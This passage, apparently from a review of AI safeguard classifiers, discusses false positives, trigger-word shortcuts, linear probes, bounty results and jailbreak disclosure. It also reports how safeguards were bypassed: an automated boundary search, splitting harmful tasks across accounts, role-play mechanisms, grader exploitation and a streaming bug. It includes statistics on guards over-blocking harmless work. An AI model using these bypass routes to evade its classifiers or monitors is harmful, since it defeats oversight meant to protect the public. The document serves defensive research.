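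In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by finding subjects that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the harmless categories and retraining. False positives caused by a wider or vaguer definition are therefore among the easier ones to fix, provided someone notices which subjects are affected.

### Trigger words

Attackers often need words such as "ignore" in prompt injections to make the model disregard its earlier instructions. A classifier can learn to rely on such words instead of the whole sentence. Protect AI's detector, for example, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

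*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test for this shortcut. Li and Liu looked for trigger words, which rank much higher by frequency in known attacks than in harmless text, and three people with security expertise helped narrow the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, which Li and Liu reviewed by hand.

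They report accuracy, which the table converts into the share of harmless text that each system wrongly flagged.

| System | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| Protect AI Detector | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
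| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged 336 of the 339 harmless sentences with trigger words, but it also flagged nearly three-quarters of the other harmless text. Its very broad injection label may explain much of the result. The Protect AI Detector gives clearer evidence of a trigger-word shortcut, because it flagged harmless sentences with trigger words about three times as often as other harmless text.

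LlamaGuard 3 passed nearly all the harmless sentences in NotInject, but it also passed most of the attacks. Its developers trained it to recognise harmful content, and many injections contain none. A low false-positive rate on NotInject therefore means little without the system's attack detection rate.

### How a few hundred attacks made the shortcut worse

Li and Liu also recorded the results at each stage of training their own classifier. These are more useful than the comparison between products because the model and most of the data stayed the same between stages.

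| Training | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Attacks in 17 extra formats added | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Harmless trigger-word sentences also added, by further training | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% (calculated) |
| The same sentences added, with the model retrained from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

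In the second stage, Li and Liu added attacks in formats that were rare in their data, such as emails, tables and log files. These made up only 435 of the more than 76,000 training examples. The classifier then caught more attacks, but it flagged 121 NotInject sentences, up from 84, even though it flagged less of the other harmless text. A developer whose harmless test data included only ordinary text would have seen both error rates fall and released the update.

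To find the words responsible, Li and Liu gave the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't contain a real attack, so every flagged token was a false alarm. A language model then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens. When Li and Liu continued training the classifier with these sentences, most of the false alarms remained, but retraining from scratch reduced the number of flagged NotInject sentences to 43. Small, frequent updates in response to attacks may therefore leave in place shortcuts that the classifier has already learned.

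Li and Liu compared this repair with an existing method for discouraging shortcuts. The older method reduced false alarms on NotInject almost as much, to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%. The robustness trade-off predicts such a loss, but training on the sentences with trigger words avoided it.

The repaired model had an advantage on NotInject because the same language model wrote both the test sentences and the sentences used for the repair, in much the same way. It still flagged 14.3% of the other harmless text, far too much for a live service. Li and Liu later renamed the model PIGuard, the detector that best resisted the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

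More recent guard models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how the number of flagged sentences varied with the number of trigger words across the three sets of 113 sentences.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| LLaDA-Guard (the paper's own) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite Guardian showed the largest effect, flagging 2 of the sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. The increases for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard could be due to chance. Like LlamaGuard 3, these models mainly screen for harmful content, so they are less likely to learn that "ignore" signals an attack. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, also flagged none of the sentences, but it caught only 54.0% of harmful prompts in the tests by Qi and colleagues.

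### Training without disguised harmless prompts

A classifier can learn a similar shortcut from the form of a prompt. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues disguised harmless training prompts as well as harmful ones. They also measured what happened when they disguised only the harmful ones.

| Training of DARWIN-Guard | Everyday practical questions blocked (PIQA) | Harmless requests in an over-refusal test blocked (JBB-Benign) |
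|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Harmless prompts left undisguised | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 41.8% | 75.0% |

The full method made the fewest mistakes on harmless requests, but both weaker versions caught more harmful prompts, so someone who compared only true-positive rates would reject the full method.

The figures for PIQA are surprising because its questions are about practical tasks and contain no disguises. A classifier that had learned only to associate strange formatting with harm should not have flagged them. Perhaps many disguises wrap a harmful request in an ordinary practical task, and the classifier learned to flag the wrapping. Qi and colleagues do not test this, so although the effects show that the classifier learned a shortcut, we don't know exactly what it is.

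The share of harmless prompts that the full method, DARWIN-Guard, blocks depends on the test. It blocked almost none on average across six standard harmless collections, 2.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which tests for excessive refusals, and 20.0% of the prompts in JBB-Benign. YuFeng-XGuard, a competing guard model, blocked 6.0% in XSTest and 41.0% in JBB-Benign. DARWIN-Guard probably benefited from training on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which was also made to test for excessive refusals. It still blocked harmless questions on sensitive subjects far more often than ordinary questions.

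### Quick updates and forgetting

*Rapid Response* shows how a careful threshold can limit the extra refusals of harmless requests that an update causes. All five methods in the paper raised the refusal rate on WildChat, but fine-tuning the input classifier raised it least, and only slightly. After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, so a stricter threshold can't be the main reason that successful attacks fell so much.

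The test is weaker evidence about other kinds of harmless requests. The harmless training examples also came from WildChat, while the original classifier, Llama Guard 2, had probably never trained on that collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have adapted the classifier to WildChat in particular. This could hide an increase in false positives on other requests. The people who compiled WildChat had also filtered inappropriate content out of it, which probably removed many of the borderline requests that a classifier is most likely to misjudge.

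Yang and colleagues looked for forgetting directly. After each update to AdaptiveGuard, they ran it on the same 954 plain-language prompts, 314 safe and 640 unsafe. They report the F1 score, which for unsafe prompts is:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)

AdaptiveGuard's score stayed at about 85% and varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points during the updates. A version in which all weights could change scored 80%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that their smaller updates preserve old knowledge better.

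A stable F1 score doesn't show how many harmless requests the guard blocks. A score of 85% would mean that AdaptiveGuard blocked about 17% of the safe prompts if it caught 80% of the unsafe ones, but about 44% if it caught 90%. Yang and colleagues don't report the two error rates separately for this test.

The lower score is even harder to interpret because two-thirds of the test prompts are unsafe, so a guard that blocked every prompt would also have an F1 score of about 80%. The fully updated version scored between 80.0% and 80.1% on all ten attacks and blocked every jailbreak from at least five of them. These results are consistent with a guard that had learned to block nearly everything, which training on jailbreaks alone might cause. But this is only a possibility, and it assumes that the reported F1 score is for unsafe prompts.

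A separate risk is that AdaptiveGuard's detector for unfamiliar prompts sends ordinary ones into the update process. Its reported precision, the share of flagged prompts that were new jailbreaks, was 96.8%, which implies it flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would send about 350 of them into the update process. Yang and colleagues trained the guard only on correctly identified jailbreaks, so their experiment doesn't show how those false alarms would affect it.

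### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, deliberately setting its classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. The company expected this to frustrate users but accepted it to make the model's other abilities widely available.

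Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious. It says its own tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. It describes the case as a breach of the safety margin, meaning the request got past the classifier but was unlikely to be dangerous. Even so, it trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

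Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The post doesn't give the size of this increase, the number of test cases behind the 99%, or results for variants of the technique. The 99% claim therefore covers only the reported attack, which makes it the easiest of the three kinds of claim to support.

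Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Their view, as Anthropic summarizes it, concerns resistance to attack, not the effect on programmers.

Two of the four causes could explain the coding regression. Finding a vulnerability and finding an ordinary bug can involve the same work, so a rule that newly covers vulnerability research may also catch ordinary debugging. Or the classifier may have learned to associate harmless features of debugging requests with the reported attack. Anthropic could distinguish these causes by checking whether the newly blocked requests fall under its written rules, but the post contains no such analysis.

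When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the system sends it to another model, so the user still gets an answer and the block does less harm than a refusal would. In June the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5. The harm from a false positive depends on how much worse the fallback model is at the task.

### Narrowing the biology rules

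Fable 5's biology safeguards started out even broader, blocking almost all biology requests at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. It chose a very broad classifier so that it could release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier.

During the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology should see far fewer. Anthropic concedes that professional researchers can't yet use Fable 5 for drug development, because the classifier still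 blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

An 85% fall in fallbacks isn't enough to work out the remaining false-positive rate, which also depends on how many requests triggered a fallback before the update. If 90% of biology requests did so before, 13.5% still would, and if 40% did, 6% would. Some of the remaining fallbacks are intended, since they concern subjects that Anthropic still means to restrict.

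Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests and research that could be used for harm. The post gives no true-positive rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether the change reduced protection. Most of the improvement probably came from a narrower definition, because the original rules covered subjects that Anthropic never considered dangerous. Better training data may also have contributed.

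### Which causes the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for learned shortcuts. Li and Liu, and also Qi and colleagues, changed the training data while leaving the rest of their systems mostly unchanged, and false positives rose when the harmless training examples didn't match the attacks. The same experiments suggest that developers can reduce these false positives and still catch at least as many attacks as before the update.

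A wide definition best explains the early biology blocks on Fable 5, where Anthropic openly chose one. It may also contribute to the high refusal rates on advanced chemistry. Strict thresholds probably explain part of the prototype's 44%, but its successor differed in too many other ways to tell how much. The coding regression has not been measured or explained.

The evidence on forgetting is the weakest. Yang and colleagues ran a suitable test by giving the guard the same 314 safe prompts after every update, but their published score combines wrongly blocked prompts with missed attacks. Reporting how many of the 314 the guard blocked before and after each update would show whether retraining made it block more of them.

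## Classifiers that read the answer as well as the request

An input classifier has to decide before the guarded model writes anything. If an attacker scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a long document, the whole question may not appear in one place until the model writes it out at the start of its answer.

A classifier that checks only the answer has a different weakness. In the earlier word code, where "rain" meant red wine and "piano" meant a wool carpet, the answer might be "Blot the rain and rinse the piano with cold water". Without the key, the classifier can't tell that this is carpet advice. Cunningham and colleagues found both weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. For example, attackers got the guarded model to call chemicals "food flavorings".

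### The exchange classifier

Constitutional Classifiers++, described by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It first scores the request alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the guarded model writes, the classifier scores the request plus the answer so far every few tokens, and the service stops the answer if the score passes the threshold. The software saves its computation on the request so that it doesn't have to repeat it at each step.

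Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier without special training, by giving their existing input classifier the answer as well as the request. It used about 50% more computation than the older design, which had a smaller model for the answers.

Reading the answer also creates a timing problem, because chatbots normally show text as they write it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that a service must either hold text back until the classifier has checked it, which delays the first words, or show text that it can't take back.

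### A cheap first stage

To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues next built the cascade that sends about 10% of traffic to a second stage. That stage, made from Claude Haiku 4.5, takes about three times as much compute to run as the first. The cascade therefore uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, with 33% going to the first stage and 10% to the second.

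The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Most of this saving, a factor of three, came from the updated second-stage classifier rather than the cascade. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining computation, so it was the obvious place to save more.

The second stage receives only what the first stage flags, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

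### Linear probes

The guarded model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

Raw score at token t: z(t) = W · a(t) + b

Estimated chance of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a learned constant. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

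During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, because a single odd token can score high by accident and one flag is enough to end an answer. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high-scoring token alone would give a 99.97% chance of harm, but the average is −3.25, which gives about 4%. Sixteen tokens that each score 2 would give an 88% chance.

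In use, the system keeps a running average instead:

s(t) = α × z(t) + (1 − α) × s(t − 1)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest token's score in the running average. The system needs to store only one number for this average, whereas a 16-token average requires the last 16 scores.

Training the probe is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. "How do I get red wine out of" may continue with "a wool carpet", which the service forbids, or "a cotton shirt", which it allows. If both versions are equally common, ordinary training pushes the probe to give this harmless opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's error in proportion to e^s, where s is the token's averaged score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for treating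 the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges written by people whose attacks were not in its training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that used every layer of the guarded model. Using fewer layers, or leaving out the averaging or the weighting, made the probe worse. The probe almost matched the classifier made from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the raw scores of the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

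All these attacks were fixed in advance, so the test provides little evidence about how well the probe resists attackers who adapt to it. Anthropic claims in its announcement that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's activations. That may hold for ordinary users, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, attackers with full access defeated four detectors of this general kind.

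In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google tested a linear probe that read only the request and averaged over the whole prompt. It missed 99% of the cyberattack requests buried in very long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed them in the average.

| Google's probe | Long attack prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
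| Highest point of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The running average caught the attacks but raised many false alarms, because the score has many chances to cross the threshold in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The third probe, which also learned how much weight to give each token, largely avoided both problems. Cunningham and colleagues cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so their results don't show how well Anthropic's probe works on much longer ones.

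Google's third probe did much worse when another model rewrote the harmful requests as stories. It missed 42% of these rewritten requests, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The paper concludes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

*GateWatch* (2026) notes that running full-sized probes for many purposes at once takes more compute, and that the probes' decisions are hard to interpret.

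### Cost and refusals in the final system

In Anthropic's final system, the linear probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier made from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the raw scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues compare its computation and refusals with those of the three earlier designs:

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Production requests refused |
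|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers it published in 2025.

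Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They ran the system in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored the traffic without acting on the scores. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% for Anthropic's newer implementation of the older design, but higher than the rates for the two designs before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop by comparing it with the original system's 0.38%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic measured the other systems' refusals in the first week after each went into use. The final system's big improvement over the older design is that it needs less computation.

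### How often testers broke each system

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack all four systems through a bounty programme, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that would get a system to answer them all. Language models graded the answers against lists of key details. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

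The rates and 95% ranges below are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–21 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The older design had 2.1 times as many vulnerabilities per query as the exchange classifier, but this ratio is based on only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. A third would have reduced it to 1.4. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so if the two systems were equally easy to break, it would account for 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average. It would still have two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time.

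The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be anywhere from twice as easy to break as the older design to 19 times as hard. The three systems that read the whole exchange had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Pooling them gives a ratio of 2.3, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.5, so an improvement is likely but its size is unclear.

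These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that vulnerabilities are independent, and someone who finds one weakness may submit several attacks that use it. For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the conditions by replacing four of the questions, giving participants sample questions with the grading lists, and no longer deducting queries from a limited credit. Better-informed participants should find more vulnerabilities per query, but they may also make more careless attempts when queries don't use up credit, which would lower the rate. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

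The most serious attacks got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Participants found four of these against the older design, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the two-stage cascade or the final system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

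However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. In another version of the paper's abstract, they call this cascade "production-grade" and report that no attack in over 560,000 queries answered all eight questions. That result held for the bounty participants, but it did not predict what better-equipped attackers could do. The same caution applies to the final system, which participants tested with about a third as many queries.

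Some attacks worked because of bugs in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues report that such bugs can allow jailbreaks even if the classifier is perfect, so developers need to test the whole service.

### Counting blocks on an account

All the systems above classify one exchange at a time. But someone searching for a bypass usually fails many times first, and the service can record each failure. Sharma and colleagues suggested in 2025 that classifiers would need to be combined with monitoring to identify new jailbreaks.

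*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated search that relied only on whether each query was blocked. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The first figure is more than three times the number of queries in the bounty test of Anthropic's final system, though AISI doesn't say which version it attacked. The queries cost only about $330. AISI used accounts exempt from bans and expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned.

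Such a search learns by comparing requests that pass with requests that are blocked, so it can't avoid blocks. Suppose the classifier blocks a tenth of the 660,000 queries, or 66,000, and the service suspends any account with five blocks in a month. To finish within a month without losing an account, the attacker would need 16,500 accounts. An ordinary user who sends 200 requests a month, at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, would get one block every ten months on average and would almost never get five in a month.

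The rule is much harsher on people whose work resembles the forbidden subject. If the classifier blocks 3% of a chemist's harmless requests, a chemist who sends 200 requests a month gets six blocks on average and reaches five blocks in about seven months out of ten. A service therefore needs human review or different limits for such users.

Counting blocks helps only while an attacker is still searching for a bypass. A finished bypass may trigger no blocks, and anyone who has it can use it from a new account.

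Attackers can also hide suspicious requests among harmless ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two ways of examining a user's history. If a monitor reads only the latest requests, an attacker can keep the suspicious ones out of that window by sending enough harmless requests afterwards. Keeping up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, prevents this, and it improved detection in histories of up to 400 requests. Both methods depend on the service being able to trace all the requests to one person.

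Adding up suspicion across a single conversation can also fail if no message looks much more harmful than the last. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such a monitor on 6,000 conversations. Jailbreaks succeeded in 2,526 of them, but the monitor flagged only 829 conversations. Even if all 829 contained successful jailbreaks, the monitor missed two-thirds of the jailbreaks that succeeded.

### Patterns across many accounts

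AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, including those from different accounts. Suppose again that a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks 5,000 of them. If the errors are independent, chance will rarely change that number by more than about 140. An attacker whose search causes 66,000 blocks over ten days adds 6,600 a day, which more than doubles the total no matter how many accounts the attacker uses.

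Real traffic varies more than this, for example when students revise for chemistry exams. A patient attacker could also spread the search over a year, which would add only about 180 blocks a day. The service also can't tell from a rise in the total which accounts caused it.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether the guarded model's activations on a batch of prompts differ from those on attack-free traffic, and identifying the features that differ. On a public collection of jailbreaks, this method detected attacks significantly better than standard statistical tests. The main difficulty is that a batch may contain thousands of ordinary prompts for each attack, which dilutes the signal.

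None of this helps much against mosaic prompts, which split a harmful task into harmless requests, because there may be no blocked requests to count. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes linking the pieces by their content, without knowing who sent them, and reports better results than earlier defences, but this can't establish who will combine the answers.

Sun and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations. In one, an attacker controls three accounts and combines their answers. In the other, three strangers happen to send the same requests in the same order. The service observes exactly the same thing in both cases, so any rule must treat them alike, even if the service has unlimited computing power.

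If harmless users who ask for the same information as attackers mostly have established accounts, the service can be stricter with new ones. That advantage disappears when attackers can retry from new accounts and learn from each block. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. Better defences would need either other evidence, such as verified identities, or a cost for opening new accounts.

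### Privacy, delay and mistaken bans

Monitoring over time requires a service to keep data that it might otherwise delete. According to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Anthropic's policy for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, was to keep every request and answer for 30 days and flagged ones for up to two years. The security company JetStream's *AI Advisory* says that organisations whose settings prevent data retention could not use Fable 5. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that some risks show up only in patterns across many requests.

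Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic began to relax the requirement in September 2026 after business customers objected. Anthropic plans to phase in an option from autumn 2026 that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud systems they control, so Anthropic would not have to hold it. In August, OpenAI announced a different approach, meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts or answers.

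A service can also link requests without knowing a person's name. OpenAI asks developers who build on its models to send a scrambled version of each user's username or email address, so that it can block that user if it detects misuse. If a developer doesn't send these identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the developer's whole organisation instead. The identifiers don't stop someone from returning under a new account, so OpenAI tells developers to prevent that themselves.

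Mistakes at this level do more harm than one refused request. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety checks*, says the company can't currently unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI's help pages say that reporting a mistaken check does not immediately remove checks on the account.

OpenAI may hold back a suspected user's answers until additional checks are complete, before it blocks anyone. This limits the delay to people whose earlier requests raised suspicion, including some who did nothing wrong. Anthropic also uses offline monitoring, which doesn't delay answers but can detect a harmful exchange only after the user has received the text.

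## The contest between jailbreak authors and defenders

Monitoring can reveal an attack in progress, but developers also depend on outsiders who look for jailbreaks and report them. Many are hobbyists who do it for the challenge, prize money or attention on social media. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, says that more than 23,000 people belong to the Arena, its community for jailbreak and prompt-injection contests. The company builds tests from the attacks members find, and it also evaluates models privately for developers.

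Academic researchers publish many attacks, and government institutes test systems before and after release. The companies Gray Swan and Haize Labs, along with the UK's AISI, attacked prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers at its request. Competitors find jailbreaks too. The researchers who got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards work at Amazon, which develops its own language models.

Some attackers do not disclose their jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models.

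### How techniques spread and how long they last

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected jailbreak techniques for FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. They rewrote most of the prompts because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated ones. They think the mechanism, such as a role-play or a document with a gap for the model to fill, is what carries over from one system to another. They didn't check these expectations by testing copied prompts against rewritten ones.

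Their results for two versions of Grok, the model made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), give some idea of how long jailbreak mechanisms keep working. Ten of their attacks worked across most biology requests on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects they tested, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

A jailbreak, even a public one, can also stop working on one system while it still works on others. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with invented examples of a model complying, works on models without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found neither this technique nor the well-known "God-Mode" prompt among the successful attacks in Anthropic's 2024 bug bounty.

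### From discovery to patch

After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer decides how serious it is, a step called triage. Engineers then write variants of the attack, retrain the classifier and test it again. Attackers meanwhile look for a version that the retrained classifier misses, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle of attack and defence often stalls at the reporting stage. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted before they can take part. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit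 without signing such an agreement. Participants can also warn other developers, and they can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI instead provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper sent evidence of a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

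Google says such programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The rapid-response tests described earlier support this claim for variants of a known attack, but not for new families. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have a stake, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

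A non-disclosure agreement gives the developer time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. If it never expires, it may also stop the finder from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about such flaws in March 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this information-sharing agreement.

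Few response times are public. In the Fable 5 case, training and testing the new classifier took at most 18 days. That is probably faster than usual, because the model was offline until the dispute ended. Meta took from July 2024 until the following spring to replace PromptGuard, though it built a new model rather than patching the old one.

Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but it has not promised to finish the work by a set time. It has also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

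Since 1988, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of software flaws, passed them to every affected company and published them once fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also publish how long each developer takes to fix them.

### The 2024 bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications for Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers and invited 405 people. They estimate that 183 of those invited were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and having at least three blocked. Over two months, these participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

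Each participant looked for one technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report and $95,000 in total.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed on all ten, but it relied on a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

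The best reports mostly exploited the grading. As in the 2026 tests, a language model graded answers against lists of key details. Participants scored points by rewording the question until it sounded harmless. In the carpet example, someone might ask for a long, technical account of how liquids leave natural fibres. Participants also sought very long answers, which matched more items on the list. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

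If so, the nine best reports overstate how badly the classifiers failed. But people who are paid for points have little reason to look for answers that would actually help someone build a weapon. The bounty is therefore weaker evidence about attackers who want such answers. The prototype's very high refusal rate also made it a harder target than anything a company could sell.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against systems with different safeguards. Success again means an answer with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model's.

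| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | About 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of the reduction came from the input classifier. The first figure is probably low because participants had changed the questions so much that even a model that complied often produced nothing harmful. Participants were attacking both classifiers together, so someone who faced only the input classifier might have found better ways past it.

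### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers covering chemical weapons. No one got the model to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

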